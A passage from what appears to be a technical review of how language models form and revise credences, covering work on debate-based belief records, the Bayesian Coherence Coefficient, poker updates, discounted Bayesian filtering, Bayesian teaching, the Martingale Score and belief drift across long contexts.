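The thesis formula has similar problems. Three claims at 0.8 give the thesis a strength of 0.60, and a fourth claim at 0.8 raises it to 0.64. But if the thesis needs every claim to be true and the claims are independent, the fourth claim lowers its probability from 0.51 to 0.41, because that claim could also be false.

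The formula also doesn't fit when the claims are treated as separate arguments for the thesis, although more arguments should sometimes raise its strength. If a single claim at 1 entails the thesis, the thesis must also be at 1, but CHAL gives it 0.5. The formula doesn't connect a thesis to its negation either, so an agent could build one record for the thesis and another against it, with four claims at 0.8 in each, and both sides would have a strength of 0.64.

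With the default setting, the formula is the same as averaging the n claims' strengths with one imaginary claim at 0, so their sum is divided by n + 1. A new claim therefore raises the thesis strength whenever the claim is stronger than the current thesis. Three claims at 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.6, and adding a weaker claim at 0.65 raises it to 0.61. Twenty claims at 0.65 would give 0.62, even though the chance that all twenty hold is below 0.02% if they are independent.

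CHAL tells its agents to maximize thesis strength. Before each revision, the prompt includes estimates of how much an agent would gain by strengthening its claims, adding one, or retracting the weakest. A rational believer has no reason to prefer a high credence to an accurate one. Giovannelli and Kent rely on the other agents to attack inflated numbers, and code stops an agent from raising existing strengths on its own initiative. Neither safeguard removes the incentive to add claims.

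### Who decides the debate

Changes in strength depend mainly on an adjudicator, a separate language model. In each round, the agents challenge one another's entries and answer the challenges. The adjudicator scores each side from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, using a chosen system of logic and a chosen system of ethics, and combines the two scores with user-set weights. If the challenger wins by a large enough margin, the defender must weaken its belief state. If the defender wins, it may strengthen the entry. Otherwise, it records an uncertainty.

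Suppose a challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, while the defender scores 0.5 for logic and 0.7 for ethics. The challenger wins by 0.3 if all the weight is on logic, and the defender wins by the same margin if it is all on ethics. The same exchange can therefore weaken or strengthen a belief, depending on the weights.

This effect appeared in full debates. The agents and the adjudicator ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. An empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent debated whether free will exists for five rounds, and the researchers ran ten debates for each configuration from the same initial beliefs. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator judged on logic alone or on a balance of logic and ethics. The supernaturalist won when the adjudicator judged on ethics alone, using a system based on universal duties, even though its arguments were similar.

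Giovannelli and Kent take this as evidence that the adjudicator's values determine a debate's outcome, as one would expect in a system that forces agents to act on its verdicts. This dependence is hard to reconcile with their definition of strengths as subjective probabilities. Whether free will exists doesn't depend on the moral theory of whoever is judging the debate, so a credence about free will shouldn't change with that theory. The strengths are more like a record of how well a position has done under a particular set of debating rules.

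In another experiment, adding a third agent with a different outlook made all the agents' final beliefs vary less from one debate to the next. The researchers describe this as refinement, but beliefs can become more similar without becoming better. They did not measure accuracy, and they chose questions without agreed answers because they think debate is most valuable on such questions. Coherence can still be tested without agreed answers, and a method like Andrews and Sarkar's could test an agent's claims about free will as easily as its forecasts of share prices.

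### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman and colleagues developed an earlier graph method, Argumentative LLMs, to assess whether claims are true. In the version that Freedman and Toni tested, a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then one for and one against each of those. It assigns a strength to each of the six arguments and to the claim itself. A rule from computational argumentation, the study of how programs can weigh conflicting arguments, then calculates the claim's final score from these strengths. The calculation includes the strengths of opposing arguments, whereas CHAL's opposing positions have no strengths.

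Freedman and Toni found that, on average, this structure barely changed the coherence of the seven models' probabilities. The sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 71% of cases, compared with 72% when the researchers simply asked for a probability. The failure rate stayed at 42% for specific versions of claims and went from 28% to 27% for general ones. GPT-4o-mini's rates fell from 37% to 31% and from 23% to 17%, respectively, but some other models got worse. The comparison slightly disadvantages the graphs, because the researchers had the resources for only one graph per claim but averaged five direct answers.

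The method may have helped so little because it builds a separate graph for each claim. The rule organizes the arguments within a graph, but the model generates separate arguments and strengths for a claim and its negation. Nothing in the calculation requires the two final scores to add up to 1.

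## How far models move when evidence arrives

An agent's credences can be coherent before a piece of evidence arrives and coherent afterwards, and the agent may still have moved too far, or hardly at all, in between. Bayes's rule sets the distance exactly: the log-odds must change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Two multipliers, added to the rule, describe the commonest ways to get this wrong:

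new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + κ × ln(likelihood ratio)

For a Bayesian, γ and κ are both 1. If κ is below 1, the agent gives new evidence too little weight, which researchers call under-updating. If γ is below 1, the agent gives too little weight to what it believed before. After a single piece of evidence, this is base-rate neglect. Over many rounds it becomes forgetting, because each round further reduces the weight of earlier evidence.

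Suppose an agent is 0.9 confident that a supplier is reliable and then learns of the late deliveries, which have a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A Bayesian agent's confidence would fall to 0.75. With κ at 0.5, it would fall only to 0.84. With γ at 0.5 instead, it would fall to 0.50.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

To work out how far a model ought to move, researchers need its likelihoods as well as its credences. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, read both from the model's output probabilities. They had GPT-4o write a dataset of ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five rival answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks. For two novelists and one piece of evidence, the method works like this:

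1. The model reads an opening remark and the words "My favourite author is". The researchers record the probability that the next words are "Jane Austen" and the probability that they are "William Shakespeare". These are the priors.
2. The model reads that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen, followed by "I prefer reading". The researchers record the probability of the continuation "social observers", then do the same with Shakespeare. These are the likelihoods.
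3. The model reads "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of the two names again. These are the posteriors.
4. The expected change is the log of the likelihood for Austen divided by the likelihood for Shakespeare.
5. The observed change is the log of the posterior ratio minus the log of the prior ratio.

The researchers use ratios because nobody can list every author a person might name, and dividing one probability by another cancels out the missing names. They repeat the steps for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and opening remarks. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed changes.

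Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 2 on Austen against Shakespeare, and rates "social observers" as four times as likely from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader. The expected change in log odds is ln 4, or 1.39, which would bring the odds to 2 to 1. If the model instead ends at even odds, the observed change is ln 2, or 0.69, half the expected change.

Imran and colleagues tested five families of models that had only been pre-trained, not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The table gives the smallest and largest model they list for each family. The slope is from a line fitted to the observed changes plotted against the expected changes, and would be 1 for a Bayesian.

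| Family and size (billions of parameters) | BCC | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.477 to 0.595 | 0.351 to 0.329 | 64% to 68% |
| Pythia, 0.21 to 12.0 | 0.505 to 0.681 | 0.340 to 0.396 | 64% to 74% |
| Falcon 3, 1.67 to 10.3 | 0.594 to 0.688 | 0.295 to 0.352 | 70% to 74% |
| Llama 3, 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.658 to 0.739 | 0.381 to 0.457 | 74% to 75% |
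| Qwen 2.5, 3.09 to 14.8 | 0.667 to 0.743 | 0.390 to 0.482 | 74% to 76% |

The coherence coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906 across all the models. This correlation measures how closely coherence follows size, not how coherent the models were. Even the best model in the table moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

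### What the coefficient misses

Because a correlation ignores scale, a model that always moves half the required distance has a BCC of 1, and so does a model that always moves three times the required distance. The slope does measure scale. Every model's slope was below 1, and the slopes in the table were between about 0.3 and 0.5.

The models may not have under-updated by that much. Errors in the measured likelihoods also flatten a fitted line, and the evidence included long sentences whose exact wording is very improbable, so small quirks of phrasing could add up to a large spurious likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues did find lower slopes where the evidence was less probable. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit and all the scatter came from such errors, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the correlation. That gives 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter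 Llama, 0.87 for the largest Qwen, and 1.54 for the smallest GPT-2, which would be over-updating. The larger models therefore seem to move too little even after this correction, but perhaps by 15% rather than by half.

The researchers considered scoring models by the squared difference between expected and observed changes, which would penalize a model for moving only half as far as expected. They rejected this measure because a model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed changes of zero, so it gets a perfect score even though its predictions are uninformative. They suspect that a similar measure explains why an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

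Like the test that Atwell and colleagues use, the BCC compares a model's updates with the model's own likelihoods. A model that wrongly treats people who enjoy social observers as mostly Shakespeare readers can still score perfectly by moving towards Shakespeare.

Treating these probabilities as credences is also problematic. The likelihood is the probability that a remark about taste follows the author's name, and the posterior is the probability that the name follows the remark. Bayes's rule relates the probabilities of two facts, but these are probabilities of text, and people may describe their taste in different words depending on whether they give the name first. A perfect predictor of human writing could therefore have a BCC below 1.

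### Poker hands and base rates

In card games, researchers can calculate a posterior without asking the model. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during games of two-player poker and compared each one with two exact posteriors. The "card-only" posterior counts the hands that are possible given the cards. The "strategy-aware" posterior also accounts for the opponent's actions, such as raising the bet.

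The model's beliefs were closer to the posterior based on the cards alone, as if the opponent's behaviour had had little effect on them. The difference was statistically clear but small, at 0.014 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The model made a larger error in estimating how common weak hands are. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. A starting estimate this far off makes later estimates wrong even if the model updates flawlessly. If the opponent raises, and a raise is half as likely from a trash hand as from a better one, a player who starts at 66% should end at 49%. The same update takes a player from 17% to 9%, and that player will fold to many bluffs.

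The model's updates were also flawed. Its changes in belief correlated at only about 0.06 with the changes that Bayes's rule required, and were three to six times too large. Ilanyan and Jain use the term "belief inertia" to mean that the model changed its beliefs by much the same amount however strong the evidence was. Hindsight had the same fault because it was designed to move in fixed steps.

The strategy-aware posterior depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays. A model that expected a more reckless opponent would reach a different posterior without breaking Bayes's rule, so different assumptions may explain some of the mismatch. They wouldn't explain the error about trash hands if the 66% comes mostly from counting cards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found, in three games including a form of poker, that models' updates drifted away from Bayes's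 rule as play went on.

### Irrelevant and conflicting evidence

Some evidence should not change a belief. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with supporting passages, which they altered in various ways. They tested whether confidence changed in the right direction, but not whether it changed by the right amount. The table shows average stated confidence and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions.

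| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67% | 0.925 | 73% |
| The original passage | 0.943 | 84% | 0.986 | 92% |
| About half of the passage | 0.928 | 77% | 0.948 | 82% |
| The passage plus statements contradicting it | 0.945 | 85% | 0.977 | 91% |
| Conflicting statements only | 0.827 | 57% | 0.875 | 68% |
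| A passage about another question | 0.714 | 53% | 0.861 | 70% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess | 0.835 | 85% | 0.902 | 88% |

Good evidence raised confidence in every test. A passage about another question should have left confidence unchanged, but it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than evidence for a wrong answer did. It also made the model's answers less accurate. Adding contradictions to the original passage made almost no difference to either model. The models may have recognized the false statements and rightly discounted them, or they may have overlooked them.

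Kim and colleagues compare the model's confidence in its answer with and without evidence, but Bayes's rule applies to a single fixed claim, and the model's answer may change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. If the model adopted the wrong answer given in the evidence, its confidence in its original answer may have dropped sharply, as it should have, but Kim and colleagues measured only its confidence in the new answer.

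A separate test kept the right answer in the evidence and varied its source. The comparisons included an authoritative source against an anonymous online post, and a controlled experiment against an eyewitness report. Both models stated higher confidence after the stronger evidence, so they are evidently somewhat sensitive to what makes evidence strong, though their accuracy didn't always improve with it.

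### Forgetting old evidence

The studies so far look at one or a few pieces of evidence at a time. With a long run of observations, researchers can also test whether a model treats old and new evidence alike. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the martingale property. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and several earlier papers had argued that it works like Bayesian inference.

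Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have finished treatment. A model uses their results to predict whether patient 51 will recover. It then generates results for patients 51 to 99, adds them to the prompt, and predicts whether patient 100 will recover. A single generated sequence may raise or lower the prediction, but a Bayesian model's predictions for patient 100, averaged over many sequences, must equal its original prediction for patient 51, because the generated results add no information.

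Falck and colleagues used simple synthetic data to test whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. The models passed with short sequences, but their predictions drifted in longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Everything Is Prediction*, a later review, concludes more mildly that language models pass such tests in part, and that the order of the examples can change their predictions.

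Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, propose that the departure from Bayes has a regular form. Before each new observation, their formula flattens the old beliefs:

flattened belief ∝ (old belief)^γ

With two possibilities, this multiplies the old log-odds by γ, as in the formula at the start of this section. Evidence that is n rounds old then counts for γⁿ of its original weight. At a γ of 0.9, evidence from ten rounds ago keeps about a third of its weight. Discounting also limits how sure an agent can become. If γ is 0.5 and every observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, the credence cannot rise above 0.8, however many observations arrive.

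The researchers tested small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read up to 100 rolls of a loaded die, or 100 numbers scattered around an average, and the researchers took its prediction for the next one from its output probabilities. The γ that best matched each model's predictions was below 1 for every model, and lower for models trained to follow instructions. The discounted formula fitted well, since the gap between it and the models' predictions was typically under 13% of the total error. The rest is the formula's own distance from the truth, which includes mistakes any learner makes before it has seen much data.

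But halfway through the 100 observations, the die started favouring another face, and the average jumped from 2 to −2. Forgetting is the right response to such a change. An ideal reasoner who thought the die might change would discount old rolls, but the researchers' standard of perfect memory assumes that it never does. Showing that the models forget too much would require a die that stays the same throughout. The abstract also mentions results from a simulated agent and prompts that correct the models' priors, but the paper reports neither.

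### Five choices by the same user

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a simulated user repeatedly chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences, such as a strong liking for cheap flights and no interest in duration. Because the user's preferences never change, forgetting earlier choices can only do harm. The model recommends a flight, learns which one the user wanted, and starts the next round. After each round, the researchers test its recommendations on 100 new sets of flights.

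The models are compared with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by assigning equal probability to all 624 users and applies Bayes's rule after every choice. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
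| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much.

A model can make poor recommendations even when its beliefs about the user are sound. Qiu and colleagues also had the simulated user ask the model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The calculated choices were generally better than the model's own recommendations, so the models had learned more about the user than they used when recommending flights.

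### Why the results differ

These studies seem to contradict one another. Models revised their beliefs too little in the novelist and flight tasks and too much in poker, and they favoured recent evidence in the die task.

Two of these results are compatible because they concern different weights. A fitted slope below 1 on the novelists is evidence about κ, the weight of new evidence, while Zhang and colleagues' discount is γ, the weight of old beliefs. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the same model seems to have both faults, each visible only in a task that can detect it.

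The conflict with the poker results is harder to resolve, because they differ from the novelist results in the model, the way of measuring beliefs and the standard of correctness. The difference in standard probably explains much of the conflict. In the novelist test, the model supplies its own likelihoods, so it only has to be consistent. In poker, it also has to know how strong a piece of evidence a raise is. Murphy's forecasting experiment also suggests that models are weak at judging the strength of evidence, since forecasts got worse when code combined Gemini's explicit ratings of the evidence. Size alone can't explain the poker results, because the poker model had 70 billion parameters and a close relative of the same size learned more from the flights than any other untrained model.

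Whether models appear to respond to evidence can depend on how researchers measure their confidence, even when the model and the question stay the same. Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking the models, from output probabilities, and from repeated answers. When the evidence contained a correct answer reached by guessing, the models' stated confidence did not change significantly, but the other two measures rose slightly.

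### Reasoning models in 2026

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and few were built to reason at length before answering. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems with a known posterior. Each prompt lists past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and the model must give the probability of the outcome for a new case. That probability depends only on how many features are present. For each number of features present, the list contains 50 cases, and the share with the outcome exactly matches the true probability.

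With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort made no errors that lost value. Such errors appeared as the number of features grew. With five features, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost value mainly because their probabilities were wrong, not because they chose badly given those probabilities.

Some of these errors may come from a different but reasonable reading of the problem. The prompt doesn't reveal that only the number of features matters, so a model might look for past cases with the same particular features as the new one. When the researchers recalculated the correct answers under that reading, the losses shrank.

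The test can also miss small errors. Sun and colleagues score a wrong belief by the loss it causes across nine decisions, each of which calls for action above a certain probability. A belief of 0.62 where the evidence supports 0.68 is penalized only if one of the nine thresholds falls between them. Estimating a probability from a complete list is also easier than revising one. A model could make such estimates perfectly and still lower a stored 0.9 by the wrong amount after an email about late deliveries.

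### Training models to update

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on records of the flight task. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant in the records always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the records contain the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers tested the models on flights and on two tasks not used in training, choosing hotels and choosing real products in a simulated web shop. The table gives accuracy in the final round.

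| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
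| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers. Nobody can know which flight a new user wants before seeing the user choose, so at that stage the correct answer is mostly noise to a learner. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the learner can also see. Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating such guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs.

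The skill carried over to the hotel and product tasks. But both keep the format of the training data, with several rounds, a short list of options and feedback on the user's choice, so the models may have learned to do this kind of task rather than to weigh evidence in general.

When 500 human participants replaced the simulated users, the trained models again improved from round to round. The untrained models did not improve, but they did well from the start, apparently by predicting that people prefer cheap flights. As a result, the Bayesian-trained version beat the untrained one for only some models.

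Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The Bayesian-trained version matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained version. When it disagreed, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third. Reordering the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either version, so neither showed signs of forgetting.

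The researchers trained probes to read the models' beliefs about the user from their activations. In the middle layers, the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the correct posterior. Its recommendations were about as good as those beliefs allowed, whereas the oracle-trained model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations didn't use. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the oracle-trained model improved its recommendations, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. These results are better evidence of Bayesian reasoning than good recommendations alone. However, how closely a model's decoded beliefs matched the correct posterior did not predict how closely its choices followed the Assistant's, which counts against Bayesian reasoning.

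Researchers can also train models' beliefs directly. Sun and colleagues rewarded models for stating a probability p̂ close to the true posterior p\*, with a reward of 1 − (p̂ − p\*)². This improved the stated probabilities but not necessarily the models' decisions. Rewarding only the decisions led to better choices but no corresponding improvement in beliefs.

Bayesian teaching has worked much less well on a harder task, in which the model must also choose what to ask. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a model trained to imitate a Bayesian agent asked users about their taste in films and then recommended one. It succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for an exact calculation from the same answers. The model had therefore asked useful questions but failed to use most of the information in the answers. With answers to the Bayesian agent's better questions, the exact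 calculation's success rate rose to 47.3%, while the model's stayed at 8.5%.

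## Belief drift across rounds

Checking an agent's updates against Bayes's rule requires a likelihood for every piece of evidence, and nobody has those for a fifty-message conversation. The martingale property can be tested using only the agent's credences. A rational reasoner may expect its credence in a claim to change, but it can't expect that credence to rise or fall on average.

### Why the expected change is zero

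Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that a supplier is reliable and is about to read an audit. A good audit would raise its credence to 0.95, and a bad one would lower it to 0.65. The agent must then regard the two results as equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8. If it thought a good audit had a 70% chance, its expected credence after reading the audit would be 0.86, so its credence should already be 0.86 instead of 0.8.

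The general proof takes one line. Let H be the claim and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results, exactly one of which will occur:

expected future credence = Σ P(Eᵢ)·P(H|Eᵢ) = Σ P(H and Eᵢ) = P(H)

The first step holds because an agent that conditionalizes on Eᵢ will have the credence P(H|Eᵢ). The second follows from the definition of conditional probability. The third holds because if H is true, one of the results must be true too.

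The property restricts only the average change, so the agent may still think a rise more likely than a fall. It could give its credence a 90% chance of rising to 0.85 and a 10% chance of falling to 0.35, since 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 is also 0.8. The average also uses the agent's own probabilities, so the agent is not at fault if an auditor who has already written a favourable report can predict that the agent's credence will rise.

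### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a test of language models on this property. They take many questions, record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, and fit a line:

change in belief = β₀ + M × prior belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if the prior belief does not predict the change. With a positive slope, high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. At a score of 0.1, beliefs about two questions that start at 0.3 and 0.8 will on average be 0.55 apart after one step, up from 0.50.

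A judge model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning step by step and writes a probability after each step. The researchers never ask the model that produced the reasoning for its credence. They prompt the judge for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score describes how the reasoning changes a reader's estimate. Probabilities from other judge models correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78. Those from two human evaluators, who each read about 20 problems, correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

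The questions came from forecasting sites, from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions) and from peer review, where the model had to decide whether a conference should accept a paper. The table gives the scores for step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Peer review |
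|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067* | 0.073* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.050* | 0.068* |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | 0.116* | 0.103* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.121* | 0.101* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.142* | 0.089* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.104* | 0.082* |

He and colleagues also ran each test with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking and with one that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. In forecasting, the one-sided prompt raised the average score from 0.031 to 0.062 and the critical one lowered it to 0.018, so the score moved as a measure of entrenchment should.

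Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The three negative scores all came from peer review under the one-sided prompt, where entrenchment should have been strongest, possibly because the prompt pushes beliefs close to 0 or 1 early on, after which they can only move back. The researchers' average of 0.086 for peer review counts these three scores as positive. With the correct signs, the average is 0.057.

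When two copies of a model debated a question instead, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

Setups with larger scores also made less accurate forecasts. On the fitted line, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always forecasting 0.5, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly worse. The evidence is a correlation across combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method, with statistical controls for these, although He and colleagues say they demonstrated causality. They found no such link in peer review, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

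### Underconfidence and noise

A positive slope shows that the changes were predictable, but not that the model favoured its old opinion over the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on some events and 0.3 on others, and after reasoning it moves to 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is 0.5, several times larger than any score in the table. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second happen, the model began underconfident and became perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.16. If the figures are instead 70% and 30%, the Martingale Score is the same, but the model began calibrated and became overconfident, and its Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.22.

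Outcomes can distinguish the two explanations, but He and colleagues' data give some support to each. High scores were linked to poor forecasts, which favours entrenchment. But reasoning also tended to move beliefs slightly closer to the truth, as one would expect if the models had started out hesitant. The best check would be how often the events that a model first put at 0.7 came true. This can't be checked on ChangeMyView, where the scores were highest, because its questions have no agreed answers.

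Errors in measuring the prior push the slope the other way. If the judge reads a belief of 0.70 as 0.75, the prior is too high by 0.05 and the change is too low by 0.05, so high priors seem to come before falls. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If the true beliefs have variance V across questions and each reading has an independent error with variance σ², a perfectly rational agent will get a slope of

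−σ² / (V + σ²).

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors 0.05, this bias is −0.06, which is as large as many of the scores in the table but negative. Independent noise therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and might have hidden some entrenchment. But the bias may be small in their data, because the judge fills in all the beliefs for a chain of reasoning in one response, so its errors may be the same before and after a step and cancel out of the change.

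To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one round earlier, bₜ₋₁, which shares no error with the later readings:

corrected slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

They tested the ordinary and corrected slopes on a simulated agent that follows Bayes's rule exactly, with random errors added to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have wrongly suggested that the agent overreacts. The corrected slope was 0.002, and its 95% interval included zero.

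### Models that overreact to data

Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected test to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they searched for good chemical recipes and proteins. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments, and a program returned the results from existing data. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed that each ingredient belonged to the best recipe.

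Every slope was negative, the opposite of what entrenchment would produce. A second test supported this result. For a rational agent, the expected squared change in a credence p equals the expected fall in its uncertainty, p(1 − p). In the audit example, the squared change is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the uncertainty falls from 0.16 to an average of 0.1375, which is also a fall of 0.0225. The models' beliefs moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

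The correction accounts for noise but not for poorly calibrated initial confidence. An agent that starts out overconfident and then corrects itself will also have a negative slope. The models' overconfidence in their chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because they overreacted even when the researchers disguised the ingredients with unrelated names such as "birch" and "Lamborghini". Forgetting old evidence, as described in the previous section, would also produce a negative slope.

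These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose models received no new data between steps of reasoning. A model could grow more confident in its first opinion when it reasons without new data, and also abandon that opinion too quickly when results arrive.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

In the simplest case of drift, the model is given no argument or data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. Before each answer, they read the probability of every option from the model's output. They then averaged these probabilities over many separate runs to cancel out random variation in the model's answers.

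As in Falck and colleagues' test, the averages should have stayed at their starting values, but on a common-sense question they drifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when Kim and colleagues first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt. They point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, because individual runs could still move in predictable ways that cancel out.

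The method measures beliefs without a judge model and averages out sampling noise, so the drift must come from the changing context. It requires access to output probabilities and a short list of possible answers, so it can't be used for most long conversations.

### Beliefs before and after a long task

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them complete a long task, and asked the question again. In some tasks, another model argued with the first or tried to persuade it over ten rounds. The topics were moral dilemmas and requests that some models accept and others refuse. In other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched such a figure on the web, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated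 beliefs that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

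Some answers would change even if the researchers just asked the same question twice. The research column gives a rough upper limit on this random variation for the political questions. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research, so chance can't account for much of the 13.5% it changed after reading. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, the research and reading figures are so close that random variation could explain most of both. The limit doesn't apply to debate and persuasion, which used different questions.

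Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and counted movement away from the initial side as positive. GPT-5's ratings moved 29 points on average in debates. Random variation inflates this measure, because a milder rating tends to follow an unusually extreme first one.

Neither measure shows whether a change was a mistake. A model that reads a good argument about gun control may be right to change its answer. Longer reading led to more change for two conservative texts, which could happen if a reader found new arguments on every page. Two progressive texts had most of their effect early, which could happen if the reader found the main argument in the introduction.

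### An unstated choice in twenty questions

Some drift occurs because the model has no stored belief to refer back to. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a model to secretly choose an item from a list of ten numbers or ten things and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, they asked the model which item it had chosen, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question never appeared in the main game. The table gives the average percentage of turns on which the reported choice changed.

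| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

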